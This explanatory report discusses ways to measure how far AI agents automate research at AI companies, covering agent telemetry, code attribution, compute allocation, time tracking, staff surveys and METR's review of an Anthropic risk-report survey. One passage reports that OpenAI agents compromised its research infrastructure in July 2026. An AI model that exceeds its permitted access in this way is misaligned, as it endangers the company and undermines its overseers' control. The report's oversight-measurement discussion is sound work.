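How a company counts human interventions makes an even bigger difference. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks and succeed at 60, of which 35 needed help. The success rate is 60% if successes with help count and 25% if they don't. The November report gives the rate without human intervention. EconoTimes reports that this rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

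A study that counts interventions also has to define them. If a researcher looks at a chart and asks for a different scale, that could count as a correction or a new request. Such cases are probably common. In the Codex data for personal accounts, Johnston and colleagues found that the first turn of a thread was more than twice as likely as the fourth to request work that would take a person over an hour, which suggests that people make a large request and then refine it. A fall in interventions could mean that agents need less help, or that researchers have stopped checking, which would widen the oversight gap.

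OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise in success may not be due to better agents alone. OpenAI reported that between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. If researchers delegated equal numbers of each, the combined success rate would be 52%. If monitoring grew to three quarters of the total, the rate would rise to about 66% even if the agents hadn't changed. A third party can avoid this problem by asking for success rates by task and holding the mix of tasks constant, as statisticians do with age when they compare death rates between countries.

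### Merged code and who wrote it

Programmers keep shared code in a version control system, which records every change, its date and who submitted it. Merging code means adding it to the shared version, usually after a review or automatic tests, so merged code is better evidence of useful work than code an agent has only written. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were contributing code faster. The November report and Anthropic's figure of an eightfold increase both count lines of code. OpenAI's measure is "lines of code changed", which it lists alongside experiments as an output of research.

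Lines of code are a poor measure of an agent's work. An agent that replaces 400 lines of tangled code with 50 clear ones has improved the program and made it shorter. An agent that copies the same function into ten files makes the program harder to maintain but scores much higher by line count.

Version control also shows who submitted a change, which used to be a good guide to who wrote it. Now a researcher may submit 500 lines without having typed any of them. In January 2026 Cursor, which makes a coding tool, published a draft of Agent Trace, a common format for recording where code came from. Coding tools that follow it save a record with each change, which marks ranges of lines as written by a person, an AI or a mixture of the two, or as unknown. The record can also include the model's name and a link to the conversation that produced the code.

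If every tool at a company kept such records, a third party could calculate AI's share of merged code. It could also check how much AI-written code was still in use three months later and how often it needed repair, compared with human-written code. None of this would require the code to leave the company.

The labels would have gaps. Code that someone pastes in from a chatbot may have no label, and a person may rewrite half of a function that an agent wrote. If AI wrote 600 of a month's 1,000 merged lines, people wrote 250, and the other 150 are mixed, AI's share is between 60% and 75%, depending on how the mixed lines are counted. The labels also wouldn't show who came up with the ideas. A researcher may work out a new method over several weeks and have an agent write it up as code in ten minutes, and every line would carry the AI label.

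### Experiments per researcher

Running experiments is closer to the purpose of AI research than writing code is, and the systems that assign jobs to machines already log experiments. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI rose through 2026 and in August reached its highest level since the company began tracking it in January 2025. The rise coincided with greater use of Codex, but OpenAI adds that its compute has also grown significantly since 2025.

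When a company's computing power grows, it is harder to tell why it runs more experiments. Suppose a company runs three times as many experiments as a year ago and has four times as many chips. Agents may have removed a bottleneck in writing experiment code, or researchers may just be using the new chips. The number of experiments per chip has fallen by a quarter, possibly because each experiment is larger. A third party would want the number of experiments, their typical size and the total compute available, all for the same months.

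Dividing by *active* experimenters is also a problem because the average can fall when more people start running experiments. Suppose 50 people run 200 experiments a month, or four each. Agents then make experiments so easy that 50 colleagues who had never run any start running one a month each. The company now runs 250 experiments a month, but the average per active experimenter has dropped to 2.5.

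### How companies divide their compute

A company uses compute for purposes such as serving customers, large training runs, smaller experiments and, increasingly, running its own agents. Changes in the split can show where automation is increasing. If agents' share of research compute grew from 2% to 20% in a year, the company would be giving up many experiments to run them, which suggests that it finds them valuable.

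Outsiders can partly estimate how a company divides its compute between uses. Chan and colleagues recommend that third parties start with this measure and headcount, because public sources give some idea of both. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, that most of this went to research, and that only a minority of the research compute went to the final training runs of released models. Such estimates depend on what the press happens to learn about a company's finances, and they come out once a year at best.

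Internal records are far more detailed, as OpenAI's account of its response to a security incident shows. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training. On 7 August it restricted work on its Astra model to more secure environments because of early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI reported that in the following week, the computing capacity allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in the workloads it analysed. Capacity for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline.

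Readers can work out a little more from these percentages than OpenAI stated. For a 17.2% rise to replace 85% of a 59.2% fall, the other models must have started with almost three times as much capacity as the Astra class. Astra-class models therefore had about a quarter of the total before the restrictions, and the total fell by only about 2%. Anyone tracking only total compute would have seen almost no change, while the split showed researchers moving their work to models that the restrictions didn't cover. The example also shows why companies guard such data, since outsiders can use a few published percentages to work out how much of its capacity a company devotes to its newest model.

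A broader measure is the share of a company's research spending that goes to compute rather than staff. This share should rise if agents take over work from staff. Chan and colleagues suggest reporting both this share and the split of compute confidentially to governments.

The accounting needs rules, however. Suppose a company pays its researchers $250 million a year and buys $1 billion of chips that will last four years. Compute makes up 80% of first-year research spending if the company counts the whole purchase at once, but 50% if it spreads the cost evenly over the four years. Renting the chips or leaving stock awards out of researchers' pay would also change the share.

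### Missing tools and changing definitions

Changes in which tools are tracked can cause some of the largest movements in telemetry. OpenAI's September figures cover most of its researchers' use of coding agents, but not all, because the researchers' tools change quickly. If researchers move a third of their agent work to a new internal tool that the logs don't yet cover, recorded use falls by a third. When the company connects the new tool a few months later, recorded use jumps by 50%, and a reader who sees only the recent figures will take this for rapid growth. A third party should therefore ask for a list of the tools covered in each month.

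Definitions also change from one report to the next. The November success rates use an updated method, so they do not continue the September series, even though both reports group tasks by the hours a person would need. Definitions differ more between companies. The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading a task here means completing most of it from a broad request under human supervision. The measure weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on ratings by Claude. None of OpenAI's figures is equivalent to this one.

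OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. If it hired a hundred project managers who rarely used agents, the median use per researcher would fall even though nobody had changed how they worked.

### Activity and progress

If limited compute or the tasks that AI can't yet do hold research back, agent activity can rise every month without models improving any faster. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind its activity figures.

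For this reason, OpenAI's November report separates inputs, such as agent use, from outputs, which include a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. In a July note, METR (2026) points out that this kind of evidence always lags, because a gain in capability becomes visible only once a model has it. Working out how much of the gain came from AI's help with the research also requires estimating how much human researchers and additional training compute contributed. If agents at a company became much more useful in August, the effect might not appear in a model's scores until the following spring, and by then the company would probably also have more chips and different staff.

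## Software that records how researchers spend their time

Agent logs show how long agents ran and what they worked on, but little about the people running them. A researcher whose agents ran for 45 hours yesterday may have spent the day checking their output or sitting in meetings. Chan and colleagues propose time-tracking software, nicknamed "AI-powered Toggl" after a commercial time tracker. The software would capture a researcher's screen, an AI model would assign the activity to a category, and the company would report only the share of time in each category. They rate the idea as moderately feasible. Someone still has to write the software and address employees' privacy concerns, but AI should make the tracking much easier.

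### What the software would count

The proposed categories fall into two groups:

- direct research work: writing and debugging code, designing experiments, running and monitoring them, analysing results, reading papers, designing systems, meeting colleagues, and setting up infrastructure and tools
- work with AI: instructing coding assistants, reviewing what AI produces, and debugging its behaviour or output

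If researchers spent less time doing work directly and more time working with AI, Chan and colleagues would treat that as strong evidence of automation. Time spent reviewing AI output would also show how much oversight people exercise.

Waiting for an agent to finish should have its own category, because a researcher who is waiting is neither instructing the agent nor reviewing its work. The category "debugging AI behaviour" is ambiguous at a company that builds AI. A researcher investigating a model's strange answers could be correcting a coding assistant or studying the model the team is training, which is ordinary research.

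The list also has a single category for reviewing AI output, whether the output is code or data analysis. It would be more informative to give each stretch of time two labels, one for the task and one for how the researcher is doing it (directly, by instructing AI, or by reviewing AI's work). If the task labels came from Epoch AI's list, a third party could compare how many hours people and agents spend monitoring runs.

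For each category, the company would publish the median and the mean across all researchers and track both over time. The two can differ a lot when people specialise. If two members of a five-person team spend half their time on infrastructure and the other three spend none, the mean is 20% and the median is zero. Chan and colleagues warn that figures may be hard to combine for researchers with different skill levels or different kinds of problems. Separate figures for each team would help, but they could reveal the company's strategic priorities and weaknesses to competitors.

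### From screen captures to time shares

Screenshots are the most sensitive data involved, because they may show private messages or results from an unreleased model, but they could stay on the researcher's laptop. Once a minute, the software would take a screenshot, a small AI model on the laptop would label it, and the software would add a minute to the total for that label and delete the screenshot. Only a dozen or so totals would leave the laptop at the end of the week.

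A model small enough to run on a laptop will probably make more mistakes than the company's best model. Sending the images to a company server would make the labels more accurate, but staff would then have to trust the company to delete the images.

If the images are deleted and the task list changes in July, nobody can sort June's images by the new list. The software would therefore have to apply both lists for a month before the switch.

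The software only needs to run on some days. Suppose a company has 200 researchers, and the share of a day spent coding has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Recording each person on two random days a month gives 400 days of data. If the days are roughly independent, the average has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, which is enough to detect a fall from 40% to 35%. For a team of eight the margin is about 12 points, so team figures would need more days. The software should choose the days, because staff might avoid days when they expect to get little done.

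To test the software's labels, a few volunteers could keep a diary on some of the recorded days without seeing them first. The two records should be compared block by block, because errors can cancel out in the totals. Say the diaries show 30 half-hour blocks of coding and 20 of reviewing AI output. If the software labels ten of the coding blocks as review and ten of the review blocks as coding, its totals for both activities still match the diaries, even though 20 of the 50 labels are wrong.

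Such errors stop cancelling out when the mix of work changes. If coding falls to 10 blocks and review rises to 40, software with the same error rates will record about 27 blocks of coding and 23 of review, missing most of the change. The third party should therefore compare the software's record with the diary block by block, and repeat the test every few months. Where the two disagree, the diary may be wrong, so it helps to ask the volunteer about that block while they still remember the day well.

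### Diaries, random prompts and calendars

A company could also use diaries instead of software. If 200 researchers each spend ten minutes on a diary on two days a month, this takes about 67 hours of staff time each month. Researchers can record an hour at a whiteboard in a diary, and they can explain what their work was for, which is often not clear from a screen. But they may forget brief activities, such as a two-minute check on an agent, which become more common when someone runs several agents at once.

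Experience sampling relies less on memory. People get prompts on a phone or laptop at random moments and pick a category for what they were just doing. If each of the 200 researchers answers 20 prompts a month and each answer takes 15 seconds, the company collects 4,000 answers a month, which takes about 17 hours of staff time. The prompts can also include a question about how demanding the work is.

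The main weakness of prompting researchers to report what they are doing is that they may ignore the prompts when they are concentrating. If researchers spend 30% of their time coding, and answer 50% of prompts while coding but 90% at other times, coding will make up only 19% of the answers. A company can detect part of this problem by checking whether people who skip many prompts also merge more code.

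Calendar data costs almost nothing to collect and, unlike data from a newly installed tracker, may cover the period before staff had useful agents. But calendars mostly record meetings. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), software developers estimated that meetings took about 17% of their working week, so for people like them, a calendar would leave out more than four fifths of the week.

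### What developers recall and what software records

The same developers estimated that they spent 29% of their week writing code, 14% debugging and 10% running tests. The researchers had asked for the hours spent on each task regardless of AI use, so the 29% doesn't separate code that people typed from code they had AI write.

Other surveys give very different figures for coding. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites surveys by the research firm IDC and the software company Atlassian that both put it at 16% of developers' time. It also cites a figure of more than 60% for a broad definition that includes debugging and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). In a 40-hour week, that is the difference between about 6 hours and more than 24, so the definition of coding can affect the result more than any plausible error of memory.

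Another problem with the word "coding" is that developers can spend much of their time in a code editor reading code rather than writing it. *Evolving with AI* (2026), which analyses two years of code-editor logs from professional developers who use an AI assistant, describes two earlier studies of editor use. In one, developers interacted with their editor only 25% of the time. In the other, they spent 70% of their editor time reading, navigating and trying to understand code. If both results held for the same person, writing code and everything else in the editor would take less than 8% of the day. A tracker that counted every minute in the editor as writing code would overstate the time spent writing, and people who estimate their own hours may overstate it too.

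This doesn't show how wrong people's memories are, because the surveys and the logs cover different developers, and the two editor studies predate AI assistants. A proper test would compare estimates with recordings for the same people in the same week. A company that installed the tracker could easily run one by asking staff to guess their hours before they saw the totals. *Time Warp* (2025), a study of developers' ideal and actual working weeks, asked about the past week to reduce the effect of day-to-day variation, although a week is harder to remember than a day.

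*Time Warp* also notes that earlier studies based on editor tracking left out collaboration, communication and planning. AI research involves plenty of all three, which is a good reason to track the whole screen rather than just the editor.

### When coding gives way to directing AI

Suppose a company has used the tracker for a year and reports the following averages for a 40-hour week.

| Activity | Share before | Share after | Hours before | Hours after |
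|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40% | 15% | 16 | 6 |
| Directing and reviewing AI | 10% | 45% | 4 | 18 |
| Everything else | 50% | 40% | 20 | 16 |

The invented starting point is somewhat low. *Knowledge Activation* cites a 2025 Google Cloud survey of about 5,000 people, which found that developers spent a median of two hours a day working with AI tools, or a quarter of an eight-hour day.

If the labels are accurate, researchers have moved from writing code to managing systems that write it. Four of the extra 14 hours with AI came from other work. This shift is worth investigating because OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks. If most of the 18 hours goes to checking agents' work, review may be the new bottleneck.

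The table doesn't show whether research has become faster, because the same time shares could result from faster or slower work. Before the change, coding and work with AI together took 20 hours a week, and they now take 24. Suppose those 20 hours used to produce the code for 20 experiments, at an hour each. If the researchers still produce code for 20 experiments, the code for each now takes 20% longer. If they produce code for 60, the code for each takes 24 minutes, a task speed-up of 2.5.

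AI can shift developers' time away from coding and still slow them down, as it did by 19% in METR's early-2025 trial. METR allowed AI on some issues (requests for a fix or a new feature) and not on others. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes how the researchers then labelled screen recordings of 74 issues by hand. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time coding and looking for information, and more of it prompting, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. They were also idle somewhat more. Chan and colleagues would count this kind of shift as strong evidence of automation. Today's agents are far better, but the trial shows that time shares alone aren't enough to tell whether AI speeds work up or slows it down.

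The share of time spent on an activity can also fall when the hours spent on it stay the same. A developer who codes for 50 minutes on an issue that takes 100 minutes spends half the time coding. If the issue takes 119 minutes and the coding still takes 50, the share drops to 42%. Companies should therefore publish hours as well as percentages.

More time spent on review doesn't necessarily mean closer oversight either. If weekly review time rose from two hours to nine while the number of changes to review rose from 10 to 100, the average time spent on each change would fall from 12 minutes to about five.

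OpenAI's November report classifies how researchers allocate their time as an input to research. This is sensible, since an hour of someone's time is used up whatever comes of it. The company's September breakdown by Epoch AI's categories covered agents' tokens, which can't replace data on people's hours. The share of tokens that agents use to monitor runs could grow whether researchers had stopped watching the runs themselves or were watching them more closely than ever.

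### Other reasons for the same shift

Some of the new hours recorded with AI may be work that researchers used to do away from the screen. A researcher might spend 30 hours a week at a screen, including 12 on coding and three on AI, and another ten planning experiments at a whiteboard. If the planning moves into conversations with an AI model, the tracker will record 40 hours, with 12 on coding and 13 on AI. Coding falls from 40% to 30% of recorded time and AI rises from 10% to about 33%, even though the researcher codes as much as before. A diary or random prompts would show the shift, because they also cover time away from the screen.

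The tracker also counts an easy hour the same as an exhausting one. If reviewing unfamiliar code all morning leaves someone too tired to design an experiment in the afternoon, the recorded hours understate the review's effect on their work. Prompting researchers at random times to rate their effort would give some idea of how common this is.

Changes in priorities also affect how researchers spend their time. A team that has finished building its training software and started a long training run will write less code and monitor more, whether or not it uses agents. After the security incident in July 2026, OpenAI's teams had to adapt their workflows to a more restricted research environment. A tracker would probably have shown more time going to infrastructure and tools in those weeks, for reasons unrelated to how much AI could do. A third party could ask for the dates of such events and look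 separately at teams whose goals stayed the same. If coding fell just as sharply in those teams, changed priorities probably don't explain the drop.

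## Surveys of company staff: whom to ask and what to ask

A time tracker can show that a researcher spent 18 hours last week directing agents and reviewing their work, but not what those hours achieved or whether an agent's advice changed the team's plans. Learning that requires asking the researcher, and the answer depends heavily on the wording. Technical workers in METR's spring survey, for instance, reported much larger gains in speed than in value.

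### Who counts as a researcher

Suppose a company has 1,000 technical staff, of whom 400 develop new models and 600 build products on existing ones. If AI triples each product builder's output but multiplies each researcher's by only 1.5, a survey of all 1,000 will give a median multiplier of 3. Using that figure for AI research would overstate the effect by a factor of two.

Chan and colleagues' rule for counting researchers would also work for surveys. It leaves out people who build products, features or services on existing AI systems, along with business, operations, marketing and legal staff. Some people will still have mixed jobs. In Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, a questionnaire for the company's engineers and researchers, respondents placed their role on a five-step scale from "all research" to "all engineering", so an analyst can report results for each group.

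METR recommends that AI companies ask managers, or staff who study productivity, how much more value employees now produce. They may judge more soberly than employees rating their own work, and their position is closer to that of whoever decides how much to spend on AI tools. But a manager who sees what a team delivers may not know which parts AI made possible. It seems best to ask the employees too and publish the two groups' answers separately.

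### Drawing the sample

The best way to choose whom to survey is to start from a complete staff list. The company could give a third party a list of code numbers with each person's team and seniority. The third party could pick numbers at random, and the company's own system could send the invitations. This would prevent managers from nominating the colleagues who are keenest on AI.

Surveys need to sample small teams more heavily than large ones. Chan and colleagues want to compare gains on safety teams with gains on teams that do pre-training (a model's initial training on large amounts of data). If 40 of a company's 400 researchers work on safety, a random sample of 100 will include only about ten of them. The third party could instead invite all 40 safety researchers and 60 of the other 360. For company-wide figures, it would count each answer from the second group six times, since each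 person in that group represents six researchers.

A third party can also recruit survey respondents without the company's help. METR found its 349 respondents through GitHub (a site where programmers share code), academic directories, X, and METR staff and their contacts. It paid about 70% of them an average of $200. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, recruited technical workers through Prolific and Connect, two online services whose members take part in studies, and selected people who reported suitable skills.

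With outside recruitment, the company can't choose who takes part, but few people may answer. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, although the rate was much higher among its staff and their networks. At 2%, emailing 500 researchers at one company would produce ten responses, so outside recruitment suits a survey of the whole field better than a survey of one company. METR also warns that people who finish such a survey may have thought unusually hard about AI or hold unusual views on it.

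### How many people to ask

Suppose a third party asks 16 randomly chosen researchers at a company whether AI could replace a junior colleague, and none says yes. The share of all the company's researchers who would say yes could still be as high as about 17%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the share were 17%, each randomly chosen researcher would have an 83% chance of saying no, and the chance that all 16 say no would be 0.83^16, or about 5%.

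To lower that upper limit to 5%, the third party would need 59 people who all say no, and to lower it to 1% it would need 299. These numbers assume the sample is a small part of the staff. At a company with 300 researchers, the third party might as well ask them all.

A survey also needs a fairly large sample when staff are divided on a question. If half of a random sample says yes, the margin of error is about 25 percentage points with 16 people, 10 points with 100 and 5 points with 400. A survey of 16 people could therefore easily miss a rise from 40% to 55% from one year to the next.

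### Stating the comparison

Any question about gains from AI needs to state what the respondent should compare the present with. METR's median respondent estimated that, compared with having no AI, AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. Compared with using the AI of a year earlier, the multiplier in March 2026 was about 1.5 (2 divided by 1.3). A respondent asked only "How much does AI help you?" could reasonably answer 2 or 1.5.

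Asking staff to compare their work now with work without AI is better for estimating AI's whole contribution, while asking them to compare it with work using last year's AI is better for explaining why research has recently sped up. The first comparison will become harder to make. METR's respondents had been programming for 12 years on average but had used AI agents for only seven months, so most could remember working without them. Someone who joins an AI company straight from university in 2027 may have no memory of that.

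The question should also specify whether it is about speed or value. METR points out that people asked about speed may think of the tasks they would have done without AI or the tasks they do now. Suppose a researcher spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and AI makes no difference to the rest of the week's work. Without AI, the same work would have taken 0.9 + 3 = 3.9 weeks, so the researcher could honestly report a 3.9-fold speedup. But the researcher would never have built the website without AI, and it may have added little to the project. METR guesses that respondents to Anthropic's surveys think of the tasks they do now, and so overestimate their gains.

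METR asked its value question in several ways. It asked how many copies of each person, with the same skills but no AI, their team would have to hire as a replacement. It also asked how many months people would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and what fraction of that value they would have produced in the month without AI. Someone who would have needed two months should answer that the fraction is a half, but in practice the answers to these two questions didn't match well. People also differed on which version they found most intuitive. A third party should therefore test its wording on a few employees, and ask them to explain their answers, before surveying everyone.

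Surveys can also ask how much pay staff would give up to keep their AI tools. METR's median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep the tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because most of the benefit of an employee's extra work goes to the employer. It suggests asking employers instead, and taking away some respondents' AI tools for a month so that people have a reason to answer carefully.

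### Rewriting a weak question

One of the main questions in Anthropic's questionnaire was "How does Claude currently affect your productivity?" The possible answers ran from "I get less done than before", through "no significant change" and five bands of 20 percentage points each, to "I get >100% more done in the same time".

The word "before" is ambiguous, because it could mean before the respondent used any AI or 12 months ago, which an earlier part of the questionnaire covers. "More done" could mean more code or more valuable research. The bands also meet at their edges, so someone who gains exactly 20% can choose either of two, and someone whose output has quadrupled has to choose the same answer as someone whose output has slightly more than doubled. A better version, which borrows from METR's wording, might read:

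> Think of the work you finished in the past four weeks. If you had had no AI tools, but the same colleagues and computing power, how many weeks would you have needed to produce work of equal value to your team? Give your best estimate, and the lowest and highest numbers you consider plausible.

If someone says that four weeks of their work would have taken six weeks without AI tools, their researcher speed-up is 1.5. An answer of three weeks would mean that AI slowed them down. The range they give shows how unsure they are, so a best estimate of six weeks is more informative with a range of five to seven than with a range of three to twenty. The company could then repeat the question with "only the AI tools you had a year ago" in place of "no AI tools". Asking this way won't make people good at imagining work without AI, but they will all be trying to imagine the same thing.

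### Asking task by task

Chan and colleagues would ask about each type of research task separately. Their sample questions cover:

- the percentage speed-up that people get from AI on the task
- the hours AI saves them on it each week
- how far AI could replace a newly hired junior researcher
- how their daily tasks have shifted because of AI
- how much they expect AI tools to speed up AI progress over the next six months

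The answers to the first two questions can be checked against each other. If a researcher now spends five hours a week on debugging and reports a 100% speed-up, the same work would have taken ten hours without AI, so the researcher should also report a saving of five hours. The last question is much harder for an individual researcher, who may know little about what limits progress elsewhere in the company. It would be more useful to ask research managers and the people who allocate compute.

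Using Epoch AI's task list would make the answers comparable with agent logs, but asking three questions about each of its more than sixty tasks would mean over 180 questions. Many respondents to METR's survey complained of fatigue, and the first improvement METR would make is to shorten the questionnaire. The third party could instead ask each person about ten tasks. With 300 respondents and 60 tasks, an average of 50 people would still answer about each task.

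The survey should also ask how many hours people spend on each task, since a large gain on a task that takes ten minutes a week hardly matters. When METR checked its survey answers for errors, the most common problem was working time that added up to an impossible total, such as 150% of the week. An online form can prevent this by showing a running total. METR gave points for each kind of anomaly, such as three points for claiming to have used AI agents for longer than language models. It dropped the 10 respondents, out of 359, who had too many points.

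### Repeating the survey and reporting who didn't answer

If the median gain at a company rises from 1.5 in March to 2 in September but different people answered each time, the September group may just include more enthusiasts. METR hopes to repeat its survey with the same participants, which would also let it compare their forecasts with their later answers. In spring 2026, the median respondent expected a gain of 2.5 by March 2027.

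At a fast-growing company, a survey sent only to the original respondents would soon leave out much of the staff. The third party could keep surveying these people, add a random sample of newcomers each time, and publish separate figures for those who answered both times. If it needs to improve a question, it should ask the old and new versions in the same survey once, just as it would sort logs by both versions of a task list.

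People who don't answer a survey can affect its result more than people who answer carelessly. Suppose a company invites 200 researchers, 80 respond, and 60 of those report that AI has at least doubled the value of their work. That is 75% of respondents, but the share among all 200 could be anywhere from 30%, if none of the other 120 would have agreed, to 90%, if all of them would have. A published result should therefore include how many people the company invited and how many finished the survey, broken down by team.

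Telemetry can narrow that range. The company could compare agent use between staff who answered the survey and staff who didn't, without revealing anyone's answers. If respondents ran agents for three times as many hours as nonrespondents, 75% is probably too high.

### AI's part in high-stakes decisions

Productivity questions don't reveal whether AI influences what a company decides to do, and token counts are little help either. Chan and colleagues propose a separate survey about decisions such as scaling up a training run, dividing compute between teams or deploying a model. For each decision, respondents would tick every statement that applied:

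- AI came up with options from which people chose
- AI provided analysis that informed the decision
- AI drafted the documents for it
- people adopted AI's recommendation without significant changes
- AI raised a risk or concern that changed the decision

They would also rate how crucial AI was to the decision and describe what oversight people exercised over it.

An annual survey would rely on people's memory of decisions they made months earlier. Chan and colleagues suggest adding the questions to approvals that companies already require, such as the sign-off of a training run. If a team wanted to use several thousand chips for six weeks, its leader would answer the questions about AI on the same request form that describes the run's purpose, cost and risks. The run couldn't start until someone had answered them.

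It would help if the person who approves the run answered the same questions separately. If the team leader reports that an agent wrote the plan and the approver didn't know, the company learns something about its oversight as well as its automation. At the end of the quarter, the company could report that AI analysis informed ten of twelve training runs, and that people adopted the AI's recommendation almost unchanged in four. If the number adopted almost unchanged rose to nine a year later while reviews became more cursory, there would be good reason to worry.

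Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility as low to moderate, mainly because a company has to define which decisions count. A simple rule, such as covering every run above a certain amount of compute, would be harder to dispute, though a team could split a big run into smaller ones to avoid the form. Researchers may also understate AI's part to protect their own reputations. Some of AI's influence also comes well before the sign-off. If agents chose and analysed the fifty small experiments that made a large run look promising, the team leader might honestly answer that people made the decision.

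The answers wouldn't show whether the decisions were good. A company might accept more and more of AI's recommendations and make worse choices as a result. To find out, it would have to go back to each decision some months later and compare the training run's results with those predicted in the request.

### Surveys that companies have run

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports the results of the *Claude at Work* questionnaire, which 132 of the company's engineers and researchers answered in August 2025. The company recruited them through internal channels and by approaching people on a range of teams, and then interviewed 53 of them. On average, respondents reported using Claude in 59% of their work and getting 50% more done. They estimated that these figures had been 28% and 20% a year earlier.

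The 50% average is approximate because respondents chose bands, and computing an average means picking a number for each band. The top band, which 14% of them chose, has no upper limit. Counting those people as gaining 150% rather than 100% would raise the average by seven percentage points.

Respondents estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it, and such work inflates answers about speed. More than half thought they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work to Claude, although Anthropic notes that they may have interpreted "fully delegate" differently.

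The questionnaire also shows why it is useful to let people explain their answers. Some respondents reported spending much more time on certain tasks because of Claude, which looks like a loss of time on the rating scale. Several of them had to clean up its code, but one used it to persist with tasks they would previously have abandoned.

However, the questionnaire's eleven task categories left out major parts of AI research. Nearly all were about software, such as debugging, testing and documentation, and none was about running experiments or interpreting their results, although respondents could add other tasks in their own words. Anthropic published the full list of questions, so another company could add questions about these tasks and still compare its results on the rest.

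Anthropic has also surveyed staff for its system cards, which report on a new model's abilities and risks. For Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, it asked fewer than 20 people, and Chan and colleagues note that one question was whether the model could completely automate the work of a junior machine-learning researcher. The next survey, for Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 4.6, had 16 respondents. Their reported productivity gains ranged from 30% to 700% and averaged 152%, according to a blog post by SmarterX, an AI education company. The group was so small that removing one respondent who answered 700% would lower the average to about 115%.

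| Survey | Who answered | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Staff study, August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | 50% more done on average (1.5 times) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Fewer than 20 heavy users | Median of 2 times, average above 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 staff | 152% on average (2.5 times) |
| Claude Mythos, spring 2026 | 130 staff in a poll on Slack, a workplace messaging service | 4 times |

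Some of the growth in gains shown in the table, from 1.5 to 4 within a year, is probably real, since the models improved enormously. But Anthropic surveyed a broad group in August and heavy users in November, and it asked them different questions. Sending the same questionnaire to a random sample each time would have given far better evidence of a trend, even if every answer was too high.

OpenAI's November report has a section on its researchers' perspectives on AI use. The company lists these perspectives under the process of research, next to measures of activity, rather than under outputs. This is sensible, since a researcher's opinion of AI is evidence about how the work gets done.

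### METR's review of the 16-person survey

Anthropic used the Opus 4.6 survey to help decide how dangerous the model was. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argued that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Since the model had reached the ceiling of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, the company relied mainly on the 16 employees' answers. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines how much those answers could prove.

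The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an "L4", an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and the software around it. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". METR considered this a significant problem. If all 16 respondents had thought there was a 40% chance, they would all have ticked that box, and a 40% chance of replacing entry-level researchers is not a very low risk.

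Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." METR objected that employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed these five hard, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

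Contacting only those five biases the results even if nobody pressures them. Some of the 11 who answered "unlikely" may also have misunderstood the threshold, and might have raised their estimates if asked. Anthropic could have avoided this by contacting all 16, or by choosing whom to contact before it saw the answers.

One of the five never directly gave the lower answer. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but still counted the missing answer as a no. METR's original review treated this as a significant issue. METR suggested that an accurate summary would have said that one participant did not directly answer the question and the other 15 put the chance below 50% after the follow-up. One answer matters in a sample this small. If none of 16 randomly chosen staff say yes, the true share of staff who would say yes could be as high as 17%, and a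 single yes raises that limit to about 26%.

METR also found the wording leading. The survey, titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", began with a statement that staff answers were a main input to ruling "ASL-4" in or out. ASL-4 is a level in Anthropic's safety policy that calls for stricter protections. The heading of the table with the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". An employee who thought the model might well have those capabilities would have had to contradict the heading.

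METR classed the framing, the follow-ups and the sample size as minor issues. The significant issues included the coarse answer options and people's ability to judge AI's effect on their work accurately, which METR doubts because of its own experiments. This ranking makes sense because with 160 respondents and the same options, Anthropic would have known more precisely how many staff put the chance below 50%, but not whether they meant 1% or 49%.

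METR raised another objection, which would apply to any survey question about replacing a junior researcher. AI might take over all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction of research. This would fall short of full automation but could still speed up progress dramatically and carry many of the same risks.

METR proposed several repairs:

- add an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or let people enter any percentage
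- survey more people
- describe what access they had to the model, and for how long
- use neutral wording

It also recommended that Anthropic report other evidence that might give earlier warning, such as how efficiently its algorithms use compute and how much it spends on different research inputs.

METR finished two versions of the review on 27 April 2026. The updated version allows for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make, so it leaves out two complaints, one about the miscounted answer and one about how the risk report described the improvements. The report had dropped the word "modest", which made the survey result sound slightly stronger than it was. METR advises readers to use the original version, because it covers the report as Anthropic first published it.

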